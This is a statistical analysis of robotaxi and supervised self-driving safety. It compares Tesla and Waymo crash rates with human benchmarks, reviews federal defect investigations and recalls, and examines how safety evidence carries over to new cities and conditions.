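Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. By the end of September, its driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles and had 24 reported crashes, all since May. In July, Tesla's AI chief cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The federal files show three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so the accuracy of his claim depends on what counts as notable.

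Motorhead emphasises that driverless crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September. But mileage grew faster, reaching about five times the July figure by the end of September. The crash rate appears to have halved, from roughly 20 per million miles through July to 10 per million in August and September, although with only 24 crashes the change could be chance.

Over the whole period, Tesla's driverless cars had about 12 reported crashes per million miles, with an interval from about 8 to 18. The 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox come to about 10 per million of Waymo's rider-only miles. Waymo's driverless rate must be lower, because those reports include Zoox's crashes and crashes of cars with a human driver. Tesla's robotaxis therefore probably have somewhat more reported crashes per mile than Waymo's. Most of these crashes are minor, so the difference is weak evidence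 about serious crashes.

Tesla published its first safety report on driverless rides on 22 October 2026. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, the cars had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over the same distance.

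The federal files contain at least one possible exception to the claim of no injuries. *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, from The Machine Record, reproduces a report from Dallas in September. A robotaxi with two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider later reported seeking medical care. Police would rarely record this as a crash, so Tesla may have had a reason to leave it out. Waymo's method counts any reported crash with an alleged injury.

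Even one injury crash would be fewer than the nine Tesla expected of human drivers. At Waymo's rate there would have been about two, so the injury record can't show whether Tesla's robotaxis or Waymo's cars are safer. Tesla's robotaxis ran only from 6 a.m. to midnight, so a benchmark covering all hours would be slightly too high.

The airbag record is less informative because airbag crashes are rarer. The table gives the chance that Tesla's driverless cars would have no airbag crashes in 3.1 million miles if they had the same airbag crash rate as each of four groups.

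| Group | Crashes per million miles | Expected in 3.1 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers in Waymo's areas | 1.06 | 3.3 | 4% |
| Hand-driven Teslas, off highways | 0.70 | 2.2 | 11% |
| FSD (Supervised), off highways | 0.34 | 1.1 | 35% |
| Waymo | 0.05 | 0.2 | 86% |

A clean record is therefore evidence that Tesla's robotaxis have fewer airbag crashes than average drivers in Waymo's areas. But it doesn't show whether they are as safe as Waymo's cars or only as safe as a Tesla with FSD on and its owner watching the road. The robotaxis would need about nine million driverless miles without an airbag deployment to show with 95% confidence that their deployment rate is lower than the rate with supervised FSD.

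On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this includes supervised driving. To reach that total with driverless miles alone, the fleet would have had to average about 150,000 miles a day since 18 October, more than twice its pace earlier that month. That is 150 miles a day per vehicle, based on the estimate of about 1,000 robotaxis in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). A fast-growing fleet might have driven that much, but the total probably includes miles with monitors aboard.

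Austin would be the best place to compare the two companies directly. Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles there than Waymo's cars in one week of October, although Waymo drove seven times as far nationally (Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Waymo already publishes its crash and mileage data for the city. If Tesla did the same and separated its driverless miles from its monitored ones, outsiders could compare both fleets with the same human benchmark on largely the same streets.

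### Takeover counts

Volunteers and professional testers also record how often drivers take over from FSD. The miles between takeovers can differ enormously from the distance the software could drive before crashing.

In Tesla's fixed-route tests in Europe, the car failed about once every six miles because the safety driver intervened. If each intervention had prevented a crash, the software would crash every six miles without a supervisor. Tesla's driverless cars in the United States had one reported crash of any kind about every 80,000 miles. The roads and the software differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than ten-thousandfold, so most of the interventions in Europe can't have prevented crashes.

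Drivers sometimes take over for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking a lane choice or wanting to let someone merge. They also differ in how readily they step in. Suppose two people each drive 1,000 miles with the same software on the same roads. If a cautious driver takes over 20 times and a relaxed one 4 times, the cautious driver averages 50 miles between takeovers and the relaxed one 250.

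Some testers count only critical takeovers, meaning those they believe prevented a crash or a serious traffic violation. This is more informative than counting every takeover, but the driver still has to guess what would have happened without the takeover. A company can simulate the recorded scene without it, although the result depends on how the simulated road users behave.

Takeover counts can also fall without any improvement in the software if drivers grow complacent and miss more of its errors. The average can change with the mix of volunteers, even if the software does not, because volunteers choose their own routes. Some look for difficult junctions to test, while others mostly record their commute.

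Takeover counts are most useful for comparing two software versions when the same trained drivers take the same routes under the same rules for taking over. They can't show whether either version is safer than a person, because human drivers have no takeover rate to compare with.

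## Fatal crashes, software updates and defect investigations

Average crash rates cannot yet show how often robotaxis kill people, because deaths are too rare. They also combine software versions that may differ in safety, and they exclude dangerous driving that does not end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus while children are boarding. Regulators learn about that kind of driving from individual incidents.

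### The miles needed to show a low death rate

About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far an automated fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its rate is lower. If deaths occur independently at a steady rate *r*, the chance of having none in *m* miles is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is below *r*, that chance must be no more than 5%:

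*e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles*

A fleet with exactly the national death rate would have about three deaths over that distance, and a one-in-20 chance of none.

A fleet with half the national death rate would still have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, showing that the fleet's rate is below the national rate requires enough miles that a fleet at the national rate would have only a 5% chance of one death or none. The expected number of deaths at the national rate over that distance, μ, satisfies e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.05, which gives μ = 4.74. Dividing by the national rate gives 435 million miles.

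| Deaths in the fleet's record | Expected deaths at the national rate | Miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 965 |

The company has to choose the distance in advance. If it extends the test after every death until it passes, its chance of passing wrongly rises above 5%.

The distance needed also depends on how much safer the fleet really is. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the national one would need about 580 million miles to have at least an 80% chance of demonstrating any reduction. A fleet with a rate 50% below would need about 1.8 billion miles, and one with a rate 20% below would need about 13 billion.

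The national death rate per mile is a convenient but imperfect benchmark for a robotaxi because it includes rural highways. If the rate is half as high on the streets where the robotaxi runs, all these distances double.

### Fatal crashes so far

A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below the national one. Waymo has driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, but it doesn't publish how many of its three crashes with serious or fatal injuries were fatal. If none were, its record would fall just short of that threshold. If all three were, with one death each, its estimated death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the national rate, and the true rate could be well over twice as high.

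Waymo says it has not published a comparison of fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles. It has published human benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to use them once it has driven far enough to detect a difference. For now, it counts deaths together with serious injuries. If it counted only serious injuries, a system whose crashes killed people instead of injuring them would look safe.

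Waymo has driven too few miles to claim a reduction in deaths, but it could still publish the count with its confidence interval. It does this for serious injuries in Atlanta, where its record is too short to show a difference.

Waymo also points to a simulation study of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study is evidence that the software would prevent many of the deaths human drivers now cause, but it can't include deaths from mistakes that only a robotaxi would make.

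Raw counts of fatal crashes provide little information about fault. For example, a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of blame, so this one would belong in a fatality comparison that included Dallas. The human benchmarks include such crashes too.

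Drivers have covered many miles with FSD (Supervised), but Tesla does not publish a count of deaths in those miles. At the national rate, 10 billion miles would result in about 109 deaths, enough to estimate a death rate to within about a fifth. Tesla's telemetry can also miss the most destructive crashes.

A Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man, and Tesla reported that its driver-assist system was on (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). In two other fatal crashes, Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Tesla redacted the explanations. Federal reporting rules cover crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, so none of this establishes that the software caused the deaths.

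### Pooling software releases

Each software update changes the system that researchers are evaluating. Waymo combines all its rider-only miles because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes for a precise estimate. It notes that IIHS and PARTS likewise combine different manufacturers' versions of automatic braking. Combining versions is reasonable for estimating a technology's overall effect, but it can hide a bad release.

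Suppose a fleet drives 45 million miles on an old release and 5 million on a new one that has twice the rate of injury crashes.

| Release | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 45 | 27 | 0.60 | 0.40–0.87 |
| New | 5 | 6 | 1.20 | 0.44–2.61 |
| Both | 50 | 33 | 0.66 | 0.45–0.93 |

Compared with Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77, the old release has 84% fewer injury crashes and the new one has 68% fewer. The reduction for both releases pooled is 82%, so the new release barely affects the pooled figure. Data from the new release alone don't establish whether its rate differs from the old one either, because its interval includes the old rate.

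The new release would have to drive about 15 million miles to have an 80% chance of revealing a doubling of injury crashes. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in about a month, though a newer release might replace the software before the month is over. Detecting a doubling of serious-injury crashes would take more than 800 million miles, about three times Waymo's total through June.

Pooling data across years can also understate the current software's performance. FSD's advantage over hand-driven Teslas on the same mix of roads was 33% in 2024 and 49% in 2025, so a single figure for both years would not be accurate for either.

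A company therefore can't rely on crash rates to decide whether to release an update. Waymo tests each candidate release against its own acceptance criteria and uses the later crash rate to check that process. Regulators also have trouble separating releases. In a 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks which FSD version was running in each crash under investigation. It asks for mileage by month, driving mode and car model, but not by version, so it could only estimate a crash rate for each release.

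### The main cases

NHTSA usually opens a defect case with a preliminary evaluation. It may then upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, the step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. After a recall, which for automated driving usually means a software update, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the fix worked.

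| Alleged or admitted problem | Vehicles | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| FSD in glare, fog or dust | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis from March 2026, further questions to Tesla in July |
| FSD running red lights or entering opposing lanes | 2.9 million | Preliminary evaluation from October 2025, questions to Tesla in December |
| Waymo cars passing stopped school buses | 2,895 | Recall in December 2025, recall query from November 2026 |
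| Waymo cars driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Recalls in June and November 2026, second remedy still in development |
| Waymo cars disobeying police hand signals | 4,488 | Recall in November 2026 |
| Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | Petition under review from October 2026 |

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras and has a system meant to detect when they cannot see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, up from four when the agency opened its investigation. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't recognise the problem or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact.

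Tesla reported the November 2023 fatal crash in June 2024 and began work on a software update the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also found that gaps in Tesla's data labelling may have led the company to under-report such crashes.

Nine crashes barely change the crash rate of a fleet that has hundreds of major collisions a year, but investigators could still identify what they had in common: a shared condition and a failure to warn the driver. This failure is serious because the safety of a supervised system depends on the driver knowing when to take over.

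NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. A crash rate would leave out the other 44 incidents. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light, in at least some cases after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there.

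NHTSA is also examining whether the driver could have intervened. Some drivers reported that the car moved into an opposing lane with little warning. A supervising driver can't correct an error that leaves no time to react, and an average crash rate doesn't separate those errors from ones the driver should have caught.

**Waymo and school buses.** This case began with a September 2025 video from Atlanta of a driverless Waymo that stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and past its extended stop arm while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records one incident and no crash. Because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, the agency reasoned that they had probably done the same elsewhere.

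The Austin school district eventually counted 20 incidents involving Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo told regulators that its cars had stopped for buses and then set off again too early (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025.

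The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes. Nobody was hurt, so the incident did not affect Waymo's crash rate, but investigators learned that a remote worker's wrong answer could cause the car to reverse a correct decision.

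NHTSA opened its Waymo recall query in November 2026. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the software update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's filing. The total number of incidents is not public.

The fact that most of the incidents came after the update doesn't show that it made the cars worse. Based on NHTSA's mileage figures, Waymo had driven roughly 135 million miles by mid-November 2025 and drove about the same distance again by the end of June. People were also watching for violations by then. But an effective remedy should still have left very few incidents after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

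Waymo recalled its software in June 2026 because cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. The problem returned in November, after the company had resumed freeway rides. Waymo issued a second recall for it, and on the same day issued another for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

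Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, but California's regulator called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's published crash comparison could not have revealed the problem because it excludes freeways.

NHTSA also has an open question about a crash that is included in Waymo's injury rate. In January 2026 an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. The crash is one of about 183 injury crashes in the rate. According to the NHTSA file, it was drop-off time and other children and a crossing guard were nearby, which bears on how cautiously the car should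 have been driving.

The Tesla robotaxi case is much less developed. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition supported by links to videos and lists no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

Federal records may omit some dangerous events. Senator Markey's office points out that companies don't have to report traffic violations, near misses or cars that block emergency vehicles. The senators' letter cites a news report that five Waymos obstructed first responders during a shooting, and former Tesla workers' accounts of FSD driving past a school bus with its stop arm out.

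### What a single incident proves

One well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen. We can learn little about other drivers from one human's mistake, but we can often learn about a whole fleet from one robotaxi's, because all the cars may run the same software. If one robotaxi misreads a school bus, the rest of its fleet may do the same in similar circumstances, as NHTSA correctly inferred from the Atlanta video.

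A single incident gives little information about how often a failure happens. Even if observers had noticed every failure, one in 100 million miles would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 18 million miles to one in 4 billion. Observers also miss some failures. The bus in the January incident in Austin carried cameras that film passing cars, so a district with such buses will find more violations than one without them. Austin's 20 incidents therefore don't show that Waymo's cars behave worse there than elsewhere.

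This failure would also be better measured in violations per encounter with a stopped school bus than per mile, but no source gives that rate for Waymo's cars or for human drivers. People commit this violation too, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in the January incident had human drivers.

### Defects in a system that is safer on average

Koopman notes that a car with an acceptable overall crash rate can still need a recall if a specific malfunction creates an unreasonable risk. FSD has already been recalled for this reason. Similarly, a person with a clean twenty-year driving record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus.

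Once a company knows about a flaw it can fix, the relevant comparison is with the same system without the flaw. Comparing the system with an average human driver doesn't settle whether the flaw is acceptable. The benefits and risks may also fall on different people. For example, fewer collisions at junctions across town don't compensate a child endangered by the flaw while crossing in front of a bus.

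The strongest counterargument is that withdrawing a safer system while engineers repair it could lead to more injuries. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. If human drivers took over all of the roughly four million miles the fleet drives each week, there would be about 12 more injury crashes a week. If they replaced only half the miles, because the rest were empty trips, the increase would be about five a week.

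That is a good argument against grounding the whole fleet over a rare fault, but not against restricting service where the fault occurs. After cars drove into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent remedy. It stopped driving on freeways and kept serving city streets. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied with a request to stop operating at the times when the school bus violations occurred. Such a restriction would remove a few hours of service a day and keep most of the safety benefit.

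A supervised system is harder to restrict because owners decide where to use it. Tesla can block the software from running in certain conditions, but only if the car detects them, and it often did not detect them in the visibility crashes.

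## Inferring safety where a system has not been tested

Waymo has published no crash rate for snow, for freeways or for most of the cities it has entered. Tesla has published none for customers' cars running FSD without a supervisor. Anyone estimating either system's safety in those conditions has to infer it from miles driven in other conditions.

### The formula for a new place

A system's crash rate in a new place is the average of its rates in the conditions it meets there, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

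*Crash rate in the new place = Σ (share of miles there in a condition × the system's crash rate in that condition)*

A condition can be any kind of driving that affects risk, such as rain, darkness or a rural two-lane road. In an invented example, a robotaxi has 0.04 airbag crashes per million miles on dry roads and 0.10 on wet ones. It moves to a city where 70% of driving is on dry roads, 20% on wet roads and 10% on snow. Its overall rate there will be 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × *r* = 0.048 + 0.1*r*, where *r* is its rate on snow. If *r* is 0.10, the overall rate is 0.058. If *r* is 10, the overall rate is 1.05, about the same as the human benchmark in Waymo's areas.

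Standardisation and reweighting by map cell change only the shares in this formula. They work well when the new place has a different mix of familiar conditions, as when Waymo spread from the Sunset to the rest of San Francisco. They cannot give us *r*, because there are no miles on snow to calculate it from.

The formula also assumes that a condition carries the same risk in both places. Wet roads in Phoenix and Boston may differ in drainage, lane markings and how people drive on them, so a rate from one city may be wrong for the other.

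Gaps can exist inside the operating domain too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign so rare that it appears in only a few training images. The software may never learn it, even though the sign is on roads where the car is supposed to drive. Waymo's cars drove past some stopped school buses, which were also within their operating domain.

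### How bad the untested part would have to be

Nobody can calculate *r* without miles, but anyone can calculate how large it would have to be to cancel a system's advantage. Waymo's own airbags deploy in 0.05 crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 1.06. If a share *u* of the miles in a new place is in untested conditions, the robotaxi matches people overall when

*(1 − u) × 0.05 + u × r = 1.06, so r = (1.06 − 0.05 × (1 − u)) / u*

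| Share of miles in untested conditions | Rate there that would cancel the advantage | Multiple of the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 per million miles | 95 |
| 5% | 20 | 19 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 1.06 | 1 |

If only 5% of the miles are unfamiliar, the robotaxi would have to crash about 20 times per million of those miles to be no safer than people overall. The operator would probably notice such a high rate within weeks. If 40% of the miles are unfamiliar, 2.6 crashes per million unfamiliar miles would be enough.

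A robotaxi could realistically drive as much as 40% of its miles on highways. Tesla reports that highways account for 46% of hand-driven miles in its newer North American cars. A robotaxi that replaced all of that driving would spend nearly half its miles on roads for which Waymo has published no crash rate. People crash less often on highways, so the human benchmark for streets and highways combined would also be lower than 1.06 airbag crashes per million miles. If the human rate on highways is 30% of the rate on streets, as it is for hand-driven Teslas, the robotaxi would lose its overall advantage over human drivers at about 1.5 airbag crashes per million highway miles.

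Matching the overall human crash rate is a weak standard. Suppose 5% of a robotaxi's miles are on snow and it crashes 10 times per million miles there. Its overall rate could still be about 0.55, roughly half the human benchmark, even though its rate on snow is more than nine times that benchmark. Passengers who travel in January would bear most of that risk. A city deciding whether to allow winter service needs to know the robotaxi's crash rate on snow.

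### Reusing evidence when the setting gets easier

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes counting part of a system's earlier safety evidence when the system enters a new setting, where safety engineers often count all of it or none. Its example is a car that has driven through a winter without failure and now faces summer in the same city. The paper counts evidence in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events, and estimates how likely the car is to fail in one.

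An assessor begins by stating some beliefs. In the example, the assessor is 80% confident for each season that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The 90% figure is based on a count of adverse scenarios, which make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios.

Many sets of starting probabilities fit these beliefs, which don't specify, for instance, how often the car would fail if the 80% belief turned out to be wrong. The researchers therefore use the failure-free scenarios to update every such set and keep the least favourable answer. This gives a minimum level of confidence that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

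After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, that confidence is 84% without winter evidence and about 90% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The 1,000 winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 summer ones would. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

The example's target of one failure in 1,000 scenarios is far too lenient for crashes. If each scenario covered a mile, the target would allow 1,000 failures per million miles, while human drivers have about one airbag crash per million miles. A useful claim about airbag crashes would need vastly more scenarios, and old scenarios might then help more or less than they do in this example.

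The method also depends on the new setting being easier. Robotaxi companies have mostly started in mild places and are moving to harder ones, such as from Phoenix to Denver. Without a good reason to believe that Denver is no worse, the Phoenix record is of little use to the assessor. Denver must also be no worse for the software, not just for human drivers. Low sun may trouble a camera more than winter cloud does, even if people crash less in summer. The method also assumes that the software stays the same, which it rarely does for a whole year at Waymo or Tesla.

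### Pooling cities by similarity

Insurers have to set a price for a fleet before it has any claims in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from credibility theory, which actuaries use to blend a city's own record with the average for all cities:

*Estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate, where Z = miles / (miles + K)*

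*K* is large when a city's rate fluctuates a lot by chance and small when the underlying rates differ a lot between cities. Jang applied the formula to 648 Waymo crashes from the federal reports for June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
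| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record counts for half of its estimate only after that many miles. A new city has no miles, so *Z* is zero and its estimate is the average, 5.59.

The differences between these cities are probably smaller than they look. Jang did not have each city's mileage for those months, and so divided the total in proportion to the miles Waymo had driven in each city through December 2025. That gives Austin too few miles, because Waymo's service there grew late. Judging by Waymo's totals, its cars drove about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026. If the 116 million miles were divided in proportion to each city's mileage in that half-year, the four cities' rates would range from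 4.5 to 7.0 instead of from 2.9 to 10.2, and Austin's would be 5.7.

Jang also tries to improve on the average for a new city by giving more weight to similar cities. The model divides seven cities into 5,239 hexagons about 460 metres across and describes each by its roads, junctions, land use, population and past fatal crashes. A neural network learns to represent hexagons similarly if human drivers crash about equally often in them. Averaging over the hexagons gives a similarity score for each pair of cities. Boston's score with San Francisco is 0.87, while Denver's highest scores are with Austin (0.76) and Phoenix (0.74).

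The resulting forecasts are 1.18 crashes per million miles for Boston, 0.98 for Denver and 0.68 for Miami. All three are far below the rate in any city where Waymo operates, which is odd because the forecasts draw on data from those cities. The likely cause is that the formula for new cities, in the paper's appendix, leaves out the effect of the software version. The model estimates a separate effect for each version, and the version involved in about 99% of the crashes multiplies the rate by about six. Including that factor gives roughly 7 for Boston, 6 for Denver and 4 for Miami, in line with the existing cities.

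The intervals are very wide even without this problem. Miami's runs from 0.05 to 11.3. Denver's is the narrowest, from 0.2 to 3.9, but the model's only weather measures are rain and fog, which leaves out snow, the most obvious untested condition there.

To test the similarity scores, Jang hid each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Models that allowed cities to differ did much better than one that gave every city the same crash rate, but adding the similarity scores brought no further improvement. Jang then simulated more cities and found that a single test of this kind would need about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of favouring the learned scores over a simpler measure of similarity. The simulation assumed that the learned scores were correct, so it cannot show whether they work. Waymo already operates in 15 cities, but its safety hub has results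 for only five areas.

### A Boston-trained model in Singapore

Human drivers' crashes may be a poor guide to which places are difficult for software. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*. They trained SparseDrive, a research model that plans a path from camera images, only on recordings from Boston, then ran it on recordings from three districts of Singapore.

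| Place | Average path error | Planned paths that would collide |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The path error roughly doubled, while the collision measure rose between 10 and 51 times. Those multiples are imprecise because the Boston figure is so small, but the collision measure clearly rose much more than the path error. Queenstown and One-North had almost the same path error, yet the collision measure was more than four times as high in One-North, a difference that a single rate for Singapore would have hidden.

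Fang and colleagues also let the model adjust a few thousand of its 86 million parameters as it drove. This lowered the collision measure in all three districts, to 0.06% in Queenstown, 0.25% in One-North and 0.47% in Holland Village. Even the lowest of these is several times the Boston figure.

The experiment shows that software can do well in one city and much worse in another without any fault appearing in the first city's results. It does not estimate how a commercial robotaxi would do in a new country. The researchers replayed recordings, so the model never controlled the car and other road users could not react to it. The Boston training data amount to a few hours of driving at most, and Singapore, unlike Boston, drives on the left. Companies such as Waymo also map and test a city before they carry passengers there.

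In the same paper, the researchers drew heavy artificial snow onto recorded camera images. The collision measure rose about three to six times in five models for which they give a matching figure without snow. Fog at the same severity did less harm in every case. The tests changed only the camera images, so they leave out longer stopping distances on ice.

### Miles without snow and miles without independence

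A robotaxi company can test its cars in one new condition at a time. For snow, it can start with specialist drivers in the cars, then remove them, and offer rides last. Until then, it can keep almost all of its service within tested conditions by suspending rides when snow is forecast. The miles driven with specialists have the same weakness as a driver-assist record, though, because the specialists' corrections hide some of the software's errors.

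Tesla's customers have used FSD on rural roads, in bad weather and in hundreds of places where no robotaxi runs, but only while supervising it. Because the untested share of unsupervised driving is 100%, the supervised record sets no limit on the crash rate of unsupervised driving.

The supervised crash rate can be used to estimate the software's crash rate without a driver if we can estimate the share of the software's crashes that drivers prevent. If that share is *c*, and drivers cause no crashes themselves, the rate without them is the supervised rate divided by 1 − *c*. Off highways, supervised FSD has 0.34 major collisions per million miles and hand-driven Teslas have 0.70.

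| Share of crashes that drivers prevent | Rate without a supervisor | Compared with hand-driven Teslas |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.34 | 51% lower |
| 51% | 0.70 | The same |
| 90% | 3.4 | About 5 times as high |
| 99% | 34 | About 49 times as high |

FSD would therefore lose its advantage if drivers prevented just over half of its potential crashes. Tesla's driverless robotaxis offer a hint about *c*. They had no airbag crashes in 3.1 million miles, which makes a rate above about 1 per million miles unlikely. If the software and streets were the same, drivers would be preventing no more than about two-thirds of FSD's potential crashes. But the robotaxis run a modified version of FSD in a few chosen areas with remote help, so this estimate does not extend to a customer's car on a mountain road.

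### Austin and Atlanta as tests

Every new city tests whether earlier results carry over. Waymo's combined results for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles can serve as a forecast for the two areas it later added to its hub. In the three older areas, Waymo had 0.68 injury crashes and 0.30 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed per million miles.

| | Austin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Miles (millions) | 21.1 | 8.6 |
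| Injury crashes, forecast from older areas | 14 | 6 |
| Injury crashes, actual | 11 | 7 |
| Injury crashes, human benchmark | 68 | 56 |
| Airbag crashes, forecast from older areas | 6 | 3 |
| Airbag crashes, actual | 5 | 2 |
| Airbag crashes, human benchmark | 49 | 24 |

The forecasts were close in both cities, and chance easily explains the differences. This is good evidence that Waymo's crash rate can carry over to another warm American city. However, the forecasts were reconstructed afterward. Nobody seems to have published one before the cars arrived, and the older areas' totals include miles Waymo drove after entering Austin. Waymo also chose the cities and decided when its cars were ready for them, so the result may not apply to places it considers harder.

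A test like this doesn't take long for injury crashes. Over three million miles in Austin, Waymo would have about two at its usual rate, and human drivers would have about ten. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would rarely have four or fewer. The half-million miles that IIHS had for Austin were too few, and testing for serious injuries would take far more miles.

A system can match its forecast injury rate and still fail in a new way. Waymo's injury rate in Austin was as low as forecast while its cars there were driving past stopped school buses.

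New cities will provide harder tests of safety forecasts, but outsiders can't check the results yet. Waymo has carried riders in Houston since February and has also started service in Nashville, but its hub has no results for either city (Waymo, 2026). IIHS president David Harkey warned in July that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. If Waymo published monthly miles and crashes for each new city from the first driverless day, researchers could compare forecasts with results as they came in.

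### Tesla's first customers in Europe

The Netherlands approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026, which gave Tesla a similar test with paying customers. Tesla North (2026) reports the company's figures for the first eight weeks, and *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives a later set that also covers Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium. The last column of the table is the number of collisions that hand-driven Teslas would have had over the FSD distance on that type of road.

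| Period and road | FSD: collisions / million km | By hand: collisions / million km | Expected at the hand-driven rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 5 June, highways | 0 / 16.6 | 33 / 158.7 | 3.5 |
| To 5 June, other roads | 3 / 7.0 | 109 / 152.9 | 5.0 |
| To 24 August, highways | 3 / 65.5 | 137 / 578.1 | 15.5 |
| To 24 August, other roads | 9 / 36.6 | 490 / 717.6 | 25.0 |

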